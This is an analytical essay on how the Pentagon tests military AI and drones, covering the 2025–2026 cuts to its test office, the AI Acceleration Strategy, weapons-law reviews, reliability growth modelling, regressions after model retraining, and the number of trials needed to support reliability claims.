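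In fiscal 2024 the Pentagon's test office received $10.6 million to oversee more middle-tier programmes. By February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110. For the other 95 or so, the service that wants the weapon also judges the trial, with no routine check by the test office. The office's staff told GAO that the services could use the middle-tier route to avoid operational and live-fire tests, though GAO didn't report a service doing so. A service might have good reasons to choose the middle tier, and its own test agency may still run a demanding trial.

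Hegseth wants more purchases to move at this pace. In November 2025 he announced a new "Warfighting Acquisition System". *Discussion on Hegseth memo* (Hastings, 2026) quotes the memo behind it as making speed of delivery the "organizing principle". "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in the speech that launched the system. In other words, the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that fewer soldiers have to fight without the equipment they need. This makes sense if the failures happen before fielding, but a fault that reaches a unit adds to the operational risk he wants to reduce.

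### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued the AI Acceleration Strategy, a memo meant to make the department an "AI-first" fighting force. Officials must measure how quickly they deploy AI in several flagship projects and report the results every month. The memo lists testing, evaluation and certification, as well as data sharing, contracting and hiring, among the "blockers" that the Pentagon intends to eliminate with a "wartime approach", according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide that quotes the memo.

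A Barrier Removal Board is responsible for eliminating them. It meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. On that wording, it could waive the testing manual and perhaps much of Directive 3000.09. It could not waive the operational test of a major programme or the AI duties that Congress put in the defence act for fiscal 2026. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* summarises those duties as cybersecurity frameworks, teams to assess AI, and "sandboxes", or isolated environments for trying it out.

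How much the board matters therefore depends on what it waives. Removing a form that three offices each require would not reduce safety, but dropping a trial with ordinary users might reduce it a great deal. The public would need to see the waivers to know which the board is doing.

The memo also makes "AI model parity" a primary criterion for future purchases. Vendors must enable the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. An office that wants to keep to that schedule has a month to find out which of the old model's test results still hold for the new one, though the requirement doesn't exempt new models from testing or order any unit to switch models within 30 days.

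In a speech that month, Hegseth said the department would now treat barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He is right that delay is a risk, since people can die because a warning system arrives a year late, just as they can because it is faulty. To compare the two risks, officials need to estimate both. Under the strategy they get monthly figures on how fast they deploy systems, and they will also need monthly figures on how often those systems fail.

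Not all later orders push for less testing. The June presidential memorandum also requires that AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). Each of those words would need a measurable criterion before a tester could check it. A Pentagon software instruction that took effect on 8 September connects operational evaluation to the automated systems developers use to build and release new versions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. The instruction also treats AI-written code as unverified. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that a human must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and that teams must record which models and versions they used to generate or test software. Such records would help with the version problem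 in the Anduril dispute.

Hegseth's memo on counter-drone systems, signed on 28 September, shows how a faster process could keep some discipline. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes its terms. If testing points to a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim or time-limited approval while others finish the paperwork. Services must accept each other's test results for the same system and use, and may repeat a safety review only after a material change that creates new risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

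Reusing test results is sensible when the two services have the same system and use it the same way. For learned software, retraining the model or moving it from desert to city could count as a material change, and an official under pressure to approve may not think to check whether it does. Under the memo, an official who refuses approval must also explain why. An official who approves a faulty system faces no such immediate demand, so it is easier to err by approving too much.

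### Weapons law, Britain and the EU

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, states that develop, buy or adopt a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain and the EU's member states are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons for legality under its own policy.

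A weapon that its users can't direct at a specific military target is unlawful, so lawyers who review targeting software need to know how well it distinguishes soldiers from civilians, and in what surroundings. Article 36 prescribes no test and no acceptable error rate, so the lawyers depend on whatever data the testers give them. States don't have to publish their reviews or bring in an outsider.

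The counter-drone memo sets a target of ten days for the American version of this review, counted from the day the lawyers receive the required information. Ten days may be plenty for a radio jammer, but for an interceptor with learned recognition, that depends on whether the required information includes, for example, trials of how it reacts to a crewed helicopter. Retraining is also a problem, because lawyers may approve a version tested in March and know nothing about the one that units receive in June.

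Britain's nearest equivalent to the American directive and manual is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers far more than weapons, including programs that schedule aircraft maintenance. Teams must plan verification, validation and testing over a system's whole life, assess its ethical risks, and show that it is safe and dependable enough for its intended use. Each defence organisation names a senior person who answers for its AI. The publication binds the ministry's staff, but Parliament didn't enact it. Britain also has no statutory counterpart to the Pentagon's test office.

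The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk civilian AI to test and document their systems, but it excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, including a private company that makes only military drones. If a firm also sells a military image recogniser to a border police force or a factory, the Act can apply to that use. The Act leaves the testing of purely military AI to each member state, within the limits of weapons law.

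None of these texts sets a general pass mark. Congress asks whether a weapon is "effective and suitable", the American directive refers to "sufficient confidence", and the British publication to "dependable" AI. This is reasonable, because an error rate of 5 per cent might be excellent for software used to find tanks in a forest and appalling for software used to decide whether a vehicle is an ambulance. But somebody then has to write the criteria for each system, and whoever writes them can also lower them when a programme runs late.

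### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the test office in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to test weapons on their own. A letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites two scandals behind the decision. M16 rifles had malfunctioned in soldiers' hands in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, had failed in tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for an office that would report directly to the Secretary of Defense and Congress rather than to the services. The Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York in 1985 after further tests.

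On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), states that an internal review found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. He left the office 30 civilian and 15 military posts, put its senior civilian leaders on leave, and ended contractor support within seven days. He promised savings of more than $300 million a year. Most of that must have come from contracts and other spending on test oversight rather than civil servants' pay, since even if 96 posts were lost, each would have to save over $3 million.

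The office appears to have gone from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and then recovered to 45, a little over a third of its former size. The senators' letter gives the fall from 126 to 30, but the table at the end of GAO's June report, which lists posts by department, adds up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Vacancies don't explain the gap between 126 and 89, because both figures count authorised posts. (People filled 106 of the 126, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).) A likelier explanation is that GAO's table covers only the departments that survived or had a successor. Military Times reported that the cuts abolished two directorates, one for networks, space and missile defence and the other for strategy and emerging technologies. Their posts may make up most or all of the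 missing 37, which would make both accounts right.

That 45 includes only civilians. The 30 civilian and 15 military posts in Hegseth's memo also add up to 45, but only by coincidence.

The oversight list shrank as well. It had between 237 and 266 programmes in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in 2025. (GAO's table shows 173 as the number after the cut, though Breaking Defense took it to be the number before.) Some of the programmes had finished testing, and others had merged or been cancelled, so removing them did no harm. For the rest, the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Those decisions could reflect either good judgement or a lack of people, and the senators asked Hegseth how much of the reduction was due to staffing.

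Even with the shorter list, there are now nearly four programmes for each authorised civilian post, compared with about two before. This is a crude measure, since some posts are administrative and some programmes take far more work than others, but the staff also told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, programmes in fields they didn't know, or both. One gap was expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that often defeats drones. Ending the contractor support also cut the staff off from a central store of test data for about two months.

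The office also lost standing. Its deputy directors had ranked roughly with two-star generals, which helped them in arguments with the services over weapon programmes. After the cuts, more junior staff did those jobs on top of their own. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some of the office's processes. The current director told GAO that he is trying to make the posts more senior again.

GAO concluded that the cuts increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not identify a weapon that had. Such a case would be hard for auditors to find because they would have few records of the shortfall to review.

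The public can also see less now. The senators complained that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, although the law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any classified report. The office had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts affected its work. Congress has opposed the cuts through the defence act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out his duties.

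### Does independent testing slow fielding?

The argument for the cuts depends on the claim that the office was delaying good weapons. Hegseth's memo cites an internal study that recommended the smaller staff. In August 2026, the senators were still asking to see the analysis behind it.

Evidence from before the cuts mostly contradicts this. In its annual reports for 2011 and 2014, the test office reviewed dozens of late programmes and found that faults exposed by tests had delayed many more of them than difficulties in running the tests had. The office was judging its own work, but GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) reached a compatible result. It found few significant disputes between the office and the programmes it oversaw, and those disputes added only limited cost and time.

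These studies address a narrower question than Hegseth's, because they count delay against a programme's planned schedule, which already includes time for testing. Suppose a test of a new drone takes two months, as planned, and finds a fault that takes four months to fix. The programme is four months late, and that delay would rightly be attributed to the fault in these studies. Without the test, though, units would have had the drone six months sooner, with the fault in it. Most of the programmes studied were also large and conventional, and a two-month test matters much less for a ship that takes ten years to build than for a drone whose makers change the software every few weeks.

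The Pentagon's own, more recent account of slow counter-drone fielding gives operational testing little prominence. The September memo lists four areas where obstacles should be removed: permission to operate systems and connect them to networks, access to radio frequencies, weapons safety reviews and legal reviews. A team could wait months for a frequency, and the wait would produce no evidence of whether its interceptor works. Shortening that wait would speed up fielding without losing test evidence, as would a rule against repeating the same safety review in every service.

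Shrinking the test office may slow some programmes down. The director still has to approve the operational test plan of every major weapon and report on the results before full production, and no waiver board can remove that duty. With fewer staff, who know less about each weapon, the office has to take longer over these tasks or do them less thoroughly. GAO's audit describes overloaded staff but doesn't measure how long approvals now take, so it doesn't show which is happening.

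## When does finding and fixing failures make a system reliable?

Iteration can save money by exposing faults sooner. An engineer can study a drone's drawings for months and miss a connector that shakes loose in flight, whereas one flight may expose it in a minute. Even if the drone crashes, the flight saves money if the drone costs less than the months of study. A fault also costs more to fix the later it is found, because once the drones are fielded, engineers have to recall every one instead of changing a drawing. Schmidt and Guertin give the F-35 fighter as an example. A simulator that its combat tests depended on became operational only after factories had built more than 1,000 aircraft. The tests then exposed problems that could be corrected, but they cost more to fix and left crews at greater risk than if testers had found them earlier.

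The Daily Wire defends Anduril by arguing that the company's crashes resemble those of Cold War programmes that are now famous successes, including the Thor and Sidewinder missiles and the Corona spy satellites.

The record mostly supports this. The first Thor missile, in January 1957, rose a few inches, fell back and exploded. The second flew correctly, but a safety officer destroyed it because a wiring mistake in his console made it seem to be heading the wrong way. The third blew up before launch and the fourth broke up in flight. The fifth succeeded that September, and British squadrons had Thors by 1959. The Corona spy satellite program, which used a Thor as its rocket's first stage, had about a dozen failures, starting in early 1959. Some rockets never reached orbit, and in some satellites the film became brittle in the vacuum and tore, until Kodak put it on a polyester base. In August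 1960 a capsule came back with pictures of more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 flights had covered. The Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile, missed repeatedly before it first hit a target drone in 1953. It became one of the world's most widely used air-to-air missiles, although fewer than one in five of those American crews fired over Vietnam between 1965 and 1968 brought down an aircraft.

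### The programmes that never recovered

A list of successes can't show that early failure is a good sign, because it leaves out the programmes that failed early and never recovered. The Navaho, an American cruise missile, was failing its tests in the same months as the Thor, and the Air Force cancelled it in July 1957. Thirty years later the US Army tested the Aquila, a small reconnaissance drone that had taken over a decade and about a billion dollars to develop. It met its mission requirements on 7 of 105 flights, and the Army gave up on it. Someone who saw only the first dozen tests of Corona and of the Navaho would have struggled to say which one would work. To learn what early failures predict, one would have to count how many of all the programmes that failed early went on to recover.

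*Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Research Council study commissioned by the Pentagon, reports that half of 52 major defence systems missed their reliability thresholds between 2006 and 2011, but all 52 went into full-rate production. When systems proved unreliable in operational tests, the study's expert panel could generally trace the problem to shortfalls in the earliest developmental tests. The panel found that commercial firms mostly succeed by designing reliability in from the start, while the Pentagon had relied on testing and fixing poor designs, a "predominantly unsuccessful strategy".

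These were large, conventional programmes. A company that can rebuild a cheap drone in a week gets many more attempts than the maker of an armoured vehicle, so its chances may be better. But the panel also pointed out that defence suppliers bear less of the risk of faults than commercial manufacturers do, and this applies to start-ups too. A car maker whose product breaks down loses sales and pays for warranty repairs. In defence, the government often commits to large purchases before the faults are evident, so most of the risk falls on the government and the troops. The supplier therefore has less reason to finish finding and fixing faults before it delivers.

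### Measuring reliability growth

Whether a programme is recovering is partly a matter of arithmetic. *Reliability growth* is the fall in a system's failure rate as engineers find and fix its faults. In 1964 an engineer named Duane noticed that when he plotted the total failures of aircraft equipment against total test hours, with both on logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly on a straight line. Crow later gave this pattern a statistical form, which the US Army's systems analysis agency, AMSAA, popularised. The Crow-AMSAA model states that the expected number of failures after t hours of testing is

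N(t) = λt^β

Here λ sets the overall scale, and β shows whether the system is improving. Failures arrive at a constant rate if β is 1, less and less often if it is below 1, and more and more often if it is above 1.

Suppose a drone fails ten times in its first 100 hours of testing, and its total reaches 20 by 400 hours. The total doubled while the hours quadrupled, so 2 = 4^β, and β is 0.5. The current failure rate is the slope of the curve, which works out as β × N(t)/t. At 400 hours that is 0.5 × 20/400, or 0.025 failures an hour, so the current mean time between failures is 40 hours. (Dividing 400 hours by 20 failures gives only 20 hours, because that average still includes the drone's bad early days.)

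Now suppose the total reaches 40 failures by 400 hours instead. Failures and hours have both quadrupled, so β is 1 and the drone still fails every 10 hours on average. The table adds a third drone that is getting worse. The table's last column gives each drone's chance of flying for four hours without a failure, assuming it keeps its current failure rate.

| Failures by 100 hours | Failures by 400 hours | β | Current mean time between failures | Chance of a failure-free four-hour mission |
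|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 40 hours | 90% |
| 10 | 40 | 1 | 10 hours | 67% |
| 10 | 80 | 1.5 | 3.3 hours | 30% |

If we know only that a drone failed ten times in its first 100 hours, we can't tell which row it belongs to. Similarly, we can't tell from Anduril's crashes alone whether its products are getting better. We would also need to know how many failures came later and over how many hours.

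Even then, a few failures give only a rough estimate. If analysts get a β of 0.5 from 20 failures, the data are compatible with values from about 0.3 to 0.74 under a standard calculation, so the drone is probably improving. If they get 0.5 from five failures, the range is about 0.16 to just over 1, so they can't rule out that nothing has changed.

Growth also tends to slow, because the most common faults show up first and fixing them brings the largest gains. At a β of 0.5, every doubling of the time between failures takes four times as many total test hours. The improving drone would need a total of 1,600 test hours to get from 40 hours between failures to 80. That figure may be useful for planning a budget, but it isn't a reliable forecast. The National Research Council panel accepted growth models for planning tests and, if their assumptions hold, for tracking progress. It did not support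 using them for prediction without thorough validation, which it expected would show that they fail beyond the very near future.

### When the curve misleads

The model assumes that nothing changes between tests except the fixes. In the panel's example, engineers test a system in the cold and repair some faults they find. If the next test takes place in the heat, the system may fail more often even though it has fewer faults. Easier conditions can also make a system appear to improve. A team that moves its flights from a gusty coast to a calm desert may get a β of 0.5 without having fixed anything. Planners expect some drop in reliability when a system goes from its makers to ordinary users. For a requirement of 65 hours between failures, one planning curve in the study sets a goal of 90 hours at the end of developmental testing, with an expected drop to 81 in the operational test.

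The fixes also have to work, and one good flight after a repair is weak evidence that they do. If a drone's launch tube jams in one launch out of five, the next launch has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding even if the repair did nothing. Another model in common use at the Pentagon tracks each type of fault separately and counts the expected benefit of repairs before they are tested. Suppose a loose connector caused four of the drone's ten failures in its first 100 hours, and experts judge that a new connector will prevent 90 per cent of such failures. The estimated failure rate immediately falls from 10 to 6.4 per 100 hours. The panel warned that these predicted benefits are subjective, and that an estimate which ignores faults nobody has seen yet will be too optimistic.

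Knowing what caused the failures helps predict whether fixing them will make the system reliable. Ten crashes caused by one bad connector are encouraging because one repair may prevent all such crashes, but ten different causes would suggest that many more remain undiscovered. The panel called it "disturbing" when reliability levels off well below its target while new types of failure keep appearing.

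The last assumption is that failures are counted honestly. The drone with a β of 1 had 30 failures between 100 and 400 hours. If a review board excludes 20 of them as operator error, the total at 400 hours falls to 20, β falls to 0.5, and a drone that never improved appears to have quadrupled the time between its failures. Some exclusions are fair. A badly wired console, for example, should not count as a failure of the second Thor. But scoring the towboat's capsizing as human error would have hidden a fault in the drone boat that engineers later fixed. The safest practice is to write the scoring rules before the test and to publish, at least within the ministry, how many failures the board excluded and why.

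### Why retraining is different

Replacing a drone's rotor does not change its radio, but the National Research Council panel found that correcting software sometimes introduces new defects. Software's reliability therefore often fails to rise steadily, and growth models often give poor guidance on it. Still, programmers can usually trace which parts of a conventional program depend on the line they changed. In a learned model, the same internal numbers help to process every picture. When developers retrain the model so that it stops mistaking a bus for a missile launcher, they change those numbers, which can also change its answers about tanks, tractors and ambulances.

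A *regression* is a new failure in something that used to work. For example, testers might show the reconnaissance drone's software the same 1,000 pictures before and after an update. The software could get 900 right before the update and 920 after it, but still get 30 pictures wrong that it used to get right.

| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 870 | 30 |
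| Wrong before | 50 | 50 |

Accuracy rose from 90 to 92 per cent, but the update broke 30 of the 900 cases that had worked, and three in eight of the remaining errors are new. The new errors may do more harm than the old ones, because crews have had time to learn the old software's weak spots and have come to trust it on the pictures that now fail. The overall score also doesn't show which cases broke, and would be the same whether the 30 were all blurred pictures of barns or all pictures of ambulances.

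Recent research confirms that such *negative flips* are common even when average accuracy improves. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) explains why image classifiers are prone to them when developers add categories. A classifier scores every category and picks the highest, so each new category may narrowly outscore the correct one. In one comparison on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, an update cut the error rate on the original categories from 25.55 to 22.32 per cent. About 6 in every 100 pictures went from right to wrong, which implies that about 9 went from wrong to right. An armed force that adds a vehicle type to the drone's list should therefore expect changes in how the software handles the types already there.

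Developers can reduce the number of flips by changing how they train the new model. In another comparison, Ricci and colleagues trained the new model to protect the margins by which the old one had been right, and to copy its correct answers. Flips fell by a third, from 9.15 to 6.09 per cent, and the error rate on the original categories ended slightly below the old model's. Testers still have to look for the flips that remain.

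After an update, testers can't save effort by rechecking only the pictures that the old model found hard. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to small language models and found that the old model's low confidence did not fully explain which answers went wrong. On one set of programming tasks, the old models had solved between 121 and 296 tasks, and each update broke between 17 and 40 of those. Sheng and Lu tried several warning signs, such as how unsure the new model was or how far its outputs had moved from the old one's, but the best sign depended on the task and the update. They also tried sending the riskiest cases back to the old model, which can work but requires keeping and running both versions, and a drone's small processor may not have room for both.

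When an update makes one part of a system worse in some cases, the rest of the system may not make up for it. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced a keyword search with a newer, learned one in software that looks up documents before it answers a question. In one comparison, the new search missed useful documents that the old one had found for 143 questions. The system had already been getting 119 of those questions wrong with the old search. It had answered the other 24 correctly, and losing the documents made all 24 answers wrong. So few answers went from right to wrong because most of the regressions affected questions the system was already getting wrong, not because the rest of the system compensated. In a more accurate system, more of them would presumably reach the user.

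It is hard to draw one reliability growth curve for a drone whose developers retrain it every month, because its 400 test hours might cover four models, each with its own failures. Adding those hours together assumes that each model still does well what the previous one did well. Hours that tested the airframe and motors still count. For the recognition software, testers need to compare each version with the previous one on the same cases, list what broke, and decide in advance which regressions would block a release. For example, a ministry might tolerate 30 new errors on barns but none on ambulances. It also needs enough trials of the version it intends to field, however well earlier versions performed.

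Few programmes have time for this. Schmidt and Guertin note that after each update somebody has to check that the fix didn't break other things, which is increasingly hard at the current pace. They recommend automated regression tests, which rerun old cases after every change. These work well for recognition software because a computer can process thousands of stored pictures overnight. But the tests can't show whether a crew will notice the new errors.

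### How leading companies iterate

Companies that iterate well do so without testing less. In December 2025 GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies that build complex products quickly. These companies design, test and collect user feedback in overlapping cycles until they have a first version good enough to be useful, then improve it. GAO translated this into four practices for weapons. Testers should join a programme early enough to help shape its buying strategy, test in repeated cycles that combine developmental and operational trials, and have access to the developer's *digital twin* (a detailed simulation of the product) and to its linked design data. Users should give feedback throughout.

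The Pentagon's policies reflect little of this for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most of its weapons spending. GAO also examined the acquisition and test strategies of eight programmes and found no evidence that they had used the practices. Air Force test officials said that testers historically didn't share their findings until the final report was signed, so engineers could spend weeks building on a fault that testers already knew about.

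GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which called for its test plans to describe how users would give continuing feedback. According to MeriTalk, the Navy cited a policy that already directs programmes to work with fleet operators when defining what to test. But consulting sailors about a test plan is different from asking them, after each version, whether the boat does what they need. The four sailors who objected to the drone-boat software in May 2025 had to do so in a follow-up report.

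The comparison supports part of Hegseth's complaint about slow testing. GAO calculated that major programmes now expect to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 in 2019, and it described the Pentagon's traditional testing as reactive. But it blamed much of the delay on plans that assume tests will go well. GAO mainly compared written policies and plans, so its findings don't show that weapons built using the companies' methods are more reliable. GAO finished its draft months before Hegseth's November 2025 acquisition memo and did not assess the changes he ordered.

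### Iterating with a pilot aboard

The testing of the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, is an example of careful iteration in military AI. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began with simulated dogfights, and in August 2020 a learned program beat an experienced F-16 pilot five rounds to none. The program had perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real pilot has. In December 2022 learned software started flying the actual aircraft, with safety pilots aboard who could switch it off. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to attacks. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA said the safety pilots never had to switch the software off during the dogfights.

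The pilots could have taken over if the software had made a dangerous turn, so the engineers could have collected data on the failure without losing the aircraft. The team also raised the difficulty in steps, and no combat unit depended on the software while it was changing. Engineers altered more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight on average. The flights are therefore good evidence that the team could find and fix problems safely, but much weaker evidence of how reliable the last version was. DARPA did not announce who won the dogfights or publish a record of interventions across all the flights. Outsiders could have used such a record to draw a reliability growth curve, provided that the pilots intervened by the same standard throughout.

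The US Air Force planned to keep pilots aboard for its next step, project VENOM, which fits autonomy software to six ordinary F-16s. Combat drones carry no pilot, and two American designs for uncrewed fighters, Anduril's Fury and General Atomics' YFQ-42A, had flown by the start of 2026. In December 2025 Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, working with a crewed fighter and a radar plane, destroyed a target drone over Australia with an air-to-air missile. These aircraft put no crew of their own at risk, but operators elsewhere have to do the safety pilot's job. Their command to stop has to travel by radio, and the link can fail, as Starlink did with the drone boats in August 2025. Testers of an uncrewed fighter therefore have to count failures in the link, in the abort command, and in what the aircraft does when the command doesn't arrive.

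## How many trials does a claim of reliability need?

Suppose the reconnaissance drone completes all ten of its test missions. A drone that fails one mission in four would do the same about 6 per cent of the time, so this result doesn't quite rule out a failure rate that high. The number of flights needed depends on how reliable the ministry needs the drone to be and how much risk it will accept that a less reliable drone passes by luck.

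### The zero-failure rule

Let R be the drone's reliability, the probability that it completes a mission without failure under stated conditions. If the missions don't affect one another, the probability of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or R^n. A drone with a reliability of exactly 90 per cent has a 35 per cent chance of ten clean flights, a 5.2 per cent chance of 28, and a 4.7 per cent chance of 29. So if testers demand 29 clean flights, they will pass a drone of 90 per cent reliability, or any worse one, less than one time in 20. In general, they need the smallest n for which

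R^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(R)

Statisticians call this a *confidence level* of 95 per cent. If testers used the procedure many times, the bound it gives would be correct at least 95 times in 100. This is different from a 95 per cent chance that this particular drone is as reliable as claimed, which would also depend on what the testers had reason to believe before the test. The 95 per cent level is a convention. At 80 per cent confidence, 16 flights without a failure are enough to claim 90 per cent reliability. Kalra and Paddock note in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study of driverless cars, that the car industry sometimes settles for 50 per cent confidence in components, which would require only seven.

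The table gives the number of trials needed at 95 per cent confidence.

| Reliability claimed | No failures allowed | One failure allowed | Two failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

If no failures occur, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the highest tolerable failure rate, so cutting that rate to a tenth takes ten times as many trials. Testers have to decide how many failures to allow before they start. If they plan 29 flights with no failures allowed, see one failure and then extend the test to 46, the drone gets a second chance to pass. A drone that is 90 per cent reliable then passes about 7 per cent of the time instead of 5.

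By this measure, most of the public trials described so far are very small. One success in one trial, such as the explosive drone boat's strike on a hulk in July 2026 or the Ghost Bat's missile shot over Australia, shows that the task is possible but supports a reliability of only 5 per cent. The X-62A's 21 flights would support 87 per cent if every one had succeeded on the same software, but engineers kept changing the code between flights. It takes fewer trials to show that a system is unreliable. The Aquila drone met its requirements on 7 of 105 flights, which puts its reliability below about 12 per cent.

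### Passing a bad system, rejecting a good one

The 5 per cent in the rule limits only the chance of passing a bad system. The same test can also reject a good one. In a US Army report, Ellner and Mioduski (1992) use the traditional terms *consumer's risk* for the chance of passing a bad system and *producer's risk* for the chance of rejecting a good one. The consumer is the government, and the producer is the contractor.

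| True reliability | Chance of passing 29 flights with no failures | Chance of passing 61 flights with at most two |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 95% | 23% | 41% |
| 98% | 56% | 88% |
| 99% | 75% | 98% |

A drone that is 98 per cent reliable is far better than the ministry asked for, but the 29-flight test rejects it 44 per cent of the time. The 61-flight test rejects it 12 per cent of the time and is no more likely to pass a bad drone. A contractor with a good product has reason to want the longer test, while a ministry that pays for the flights may prefer the shorter one. The contractor can also improve its chance of passing by making the drone more reliable than the contract requires.

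The traditional names, "producer's risk" and "consumer's risk", leave out the troops, who bear part of both. If the ministry accepts a bad interceptor, the people in the barracks it is meant to protect are in danger, and if it rejects a good one, they go without protection and the contractor loses a sale. Hegseth's complaint that testing can itself create operational risk is partly right, because a small, strict test rejects many good systems. The remedy is more trials, since loosening the pass mark without adding flights would only move the risk back to consumers.

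### Why there are often fewer trials than it seems

The rule assumes that trials don't affect one another and share no hidden cause of failure. Suppose a drone flies 100 sorties with ten engagements in each, and its maker reports 1,000 trials. All ten engagements in a sortie share the same light, the same crew and the same smear on the lens, so if one goes wrong the others are more likely to. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if engagements in the same sortie are unrelated and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. For N engagements in groups of m, the equivalent number of independent trials is about

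N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,000 divided by 5.5, or about 182. If no engagement failed, 1,000 independent trials would support a reliability of 99.7 per cent, but 182 would support only 98.4 per cent. The failure rate that testers can't rule out rises from 3 in 1,000 to 16 in 1,000.

The formula comes from work on the precision of averages, so it is only a guide for a test without failures. Testers also can't estimate ρ from such a test, because there are no failures to form clusters. They have to borrow a value from similar systems or assume the worst case and count the 100 sorties as 100 trials. Spreading the engagements over more sorties helps. At the same correlation, 1,000 engagements over 200 sorties, five in each, would be equivalent to about 333 independent trials.

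It is especially easy to overcount trials of learned software. If a fixed model always gives the same answer for the same picture, testing it on that picture a thousand times counts as only one trial. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly as repetitive. Ten drones running the same model over the same field at the same hour may well all miss the same tank under camouflage netting, so their flights should not be counted as ten independent trials.

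### Failures too rare to test for

Some failures must be so rare that no feasible test could show they are rare enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the testing time at NASA for systems such as aircraft controls. They took a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Testers running one unit until it failed would wait 1,141,550 years on average. With 10,000 units running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

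Predicting that failures will keep getting rarer as engineers fix faults doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose probability of failure per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 between the first bug removed and the sixth. Even if the trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

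Redundancy can make a system more reliable, but it is hard to show by how much. If three teams write the same program separately, the three versions can vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But testing whether they fail independently runs into the original problem, because someone would have to wait for the joint failures. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each received a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Adding a second image recogniser to the drone may therefore help less than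 its designers hope, since a tank under a net is hard for both to recognise.

Littlewood and Strigini also examined how much confidence a long run without failure justifies. For an observer with no earlier knowledge, the probability that software will run for another s hours after t hours without failure is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 99 per cent chance of getting through the next ten but only an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of observation first. Earlier knowledge can help, but a 1,000-hour test can support an even chance of a million failure-free hours only if the observer essentially believed the software was that reliable before the test began.

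Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating a rate like that to within 20 per cent, instead of just showing that it is low enough, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

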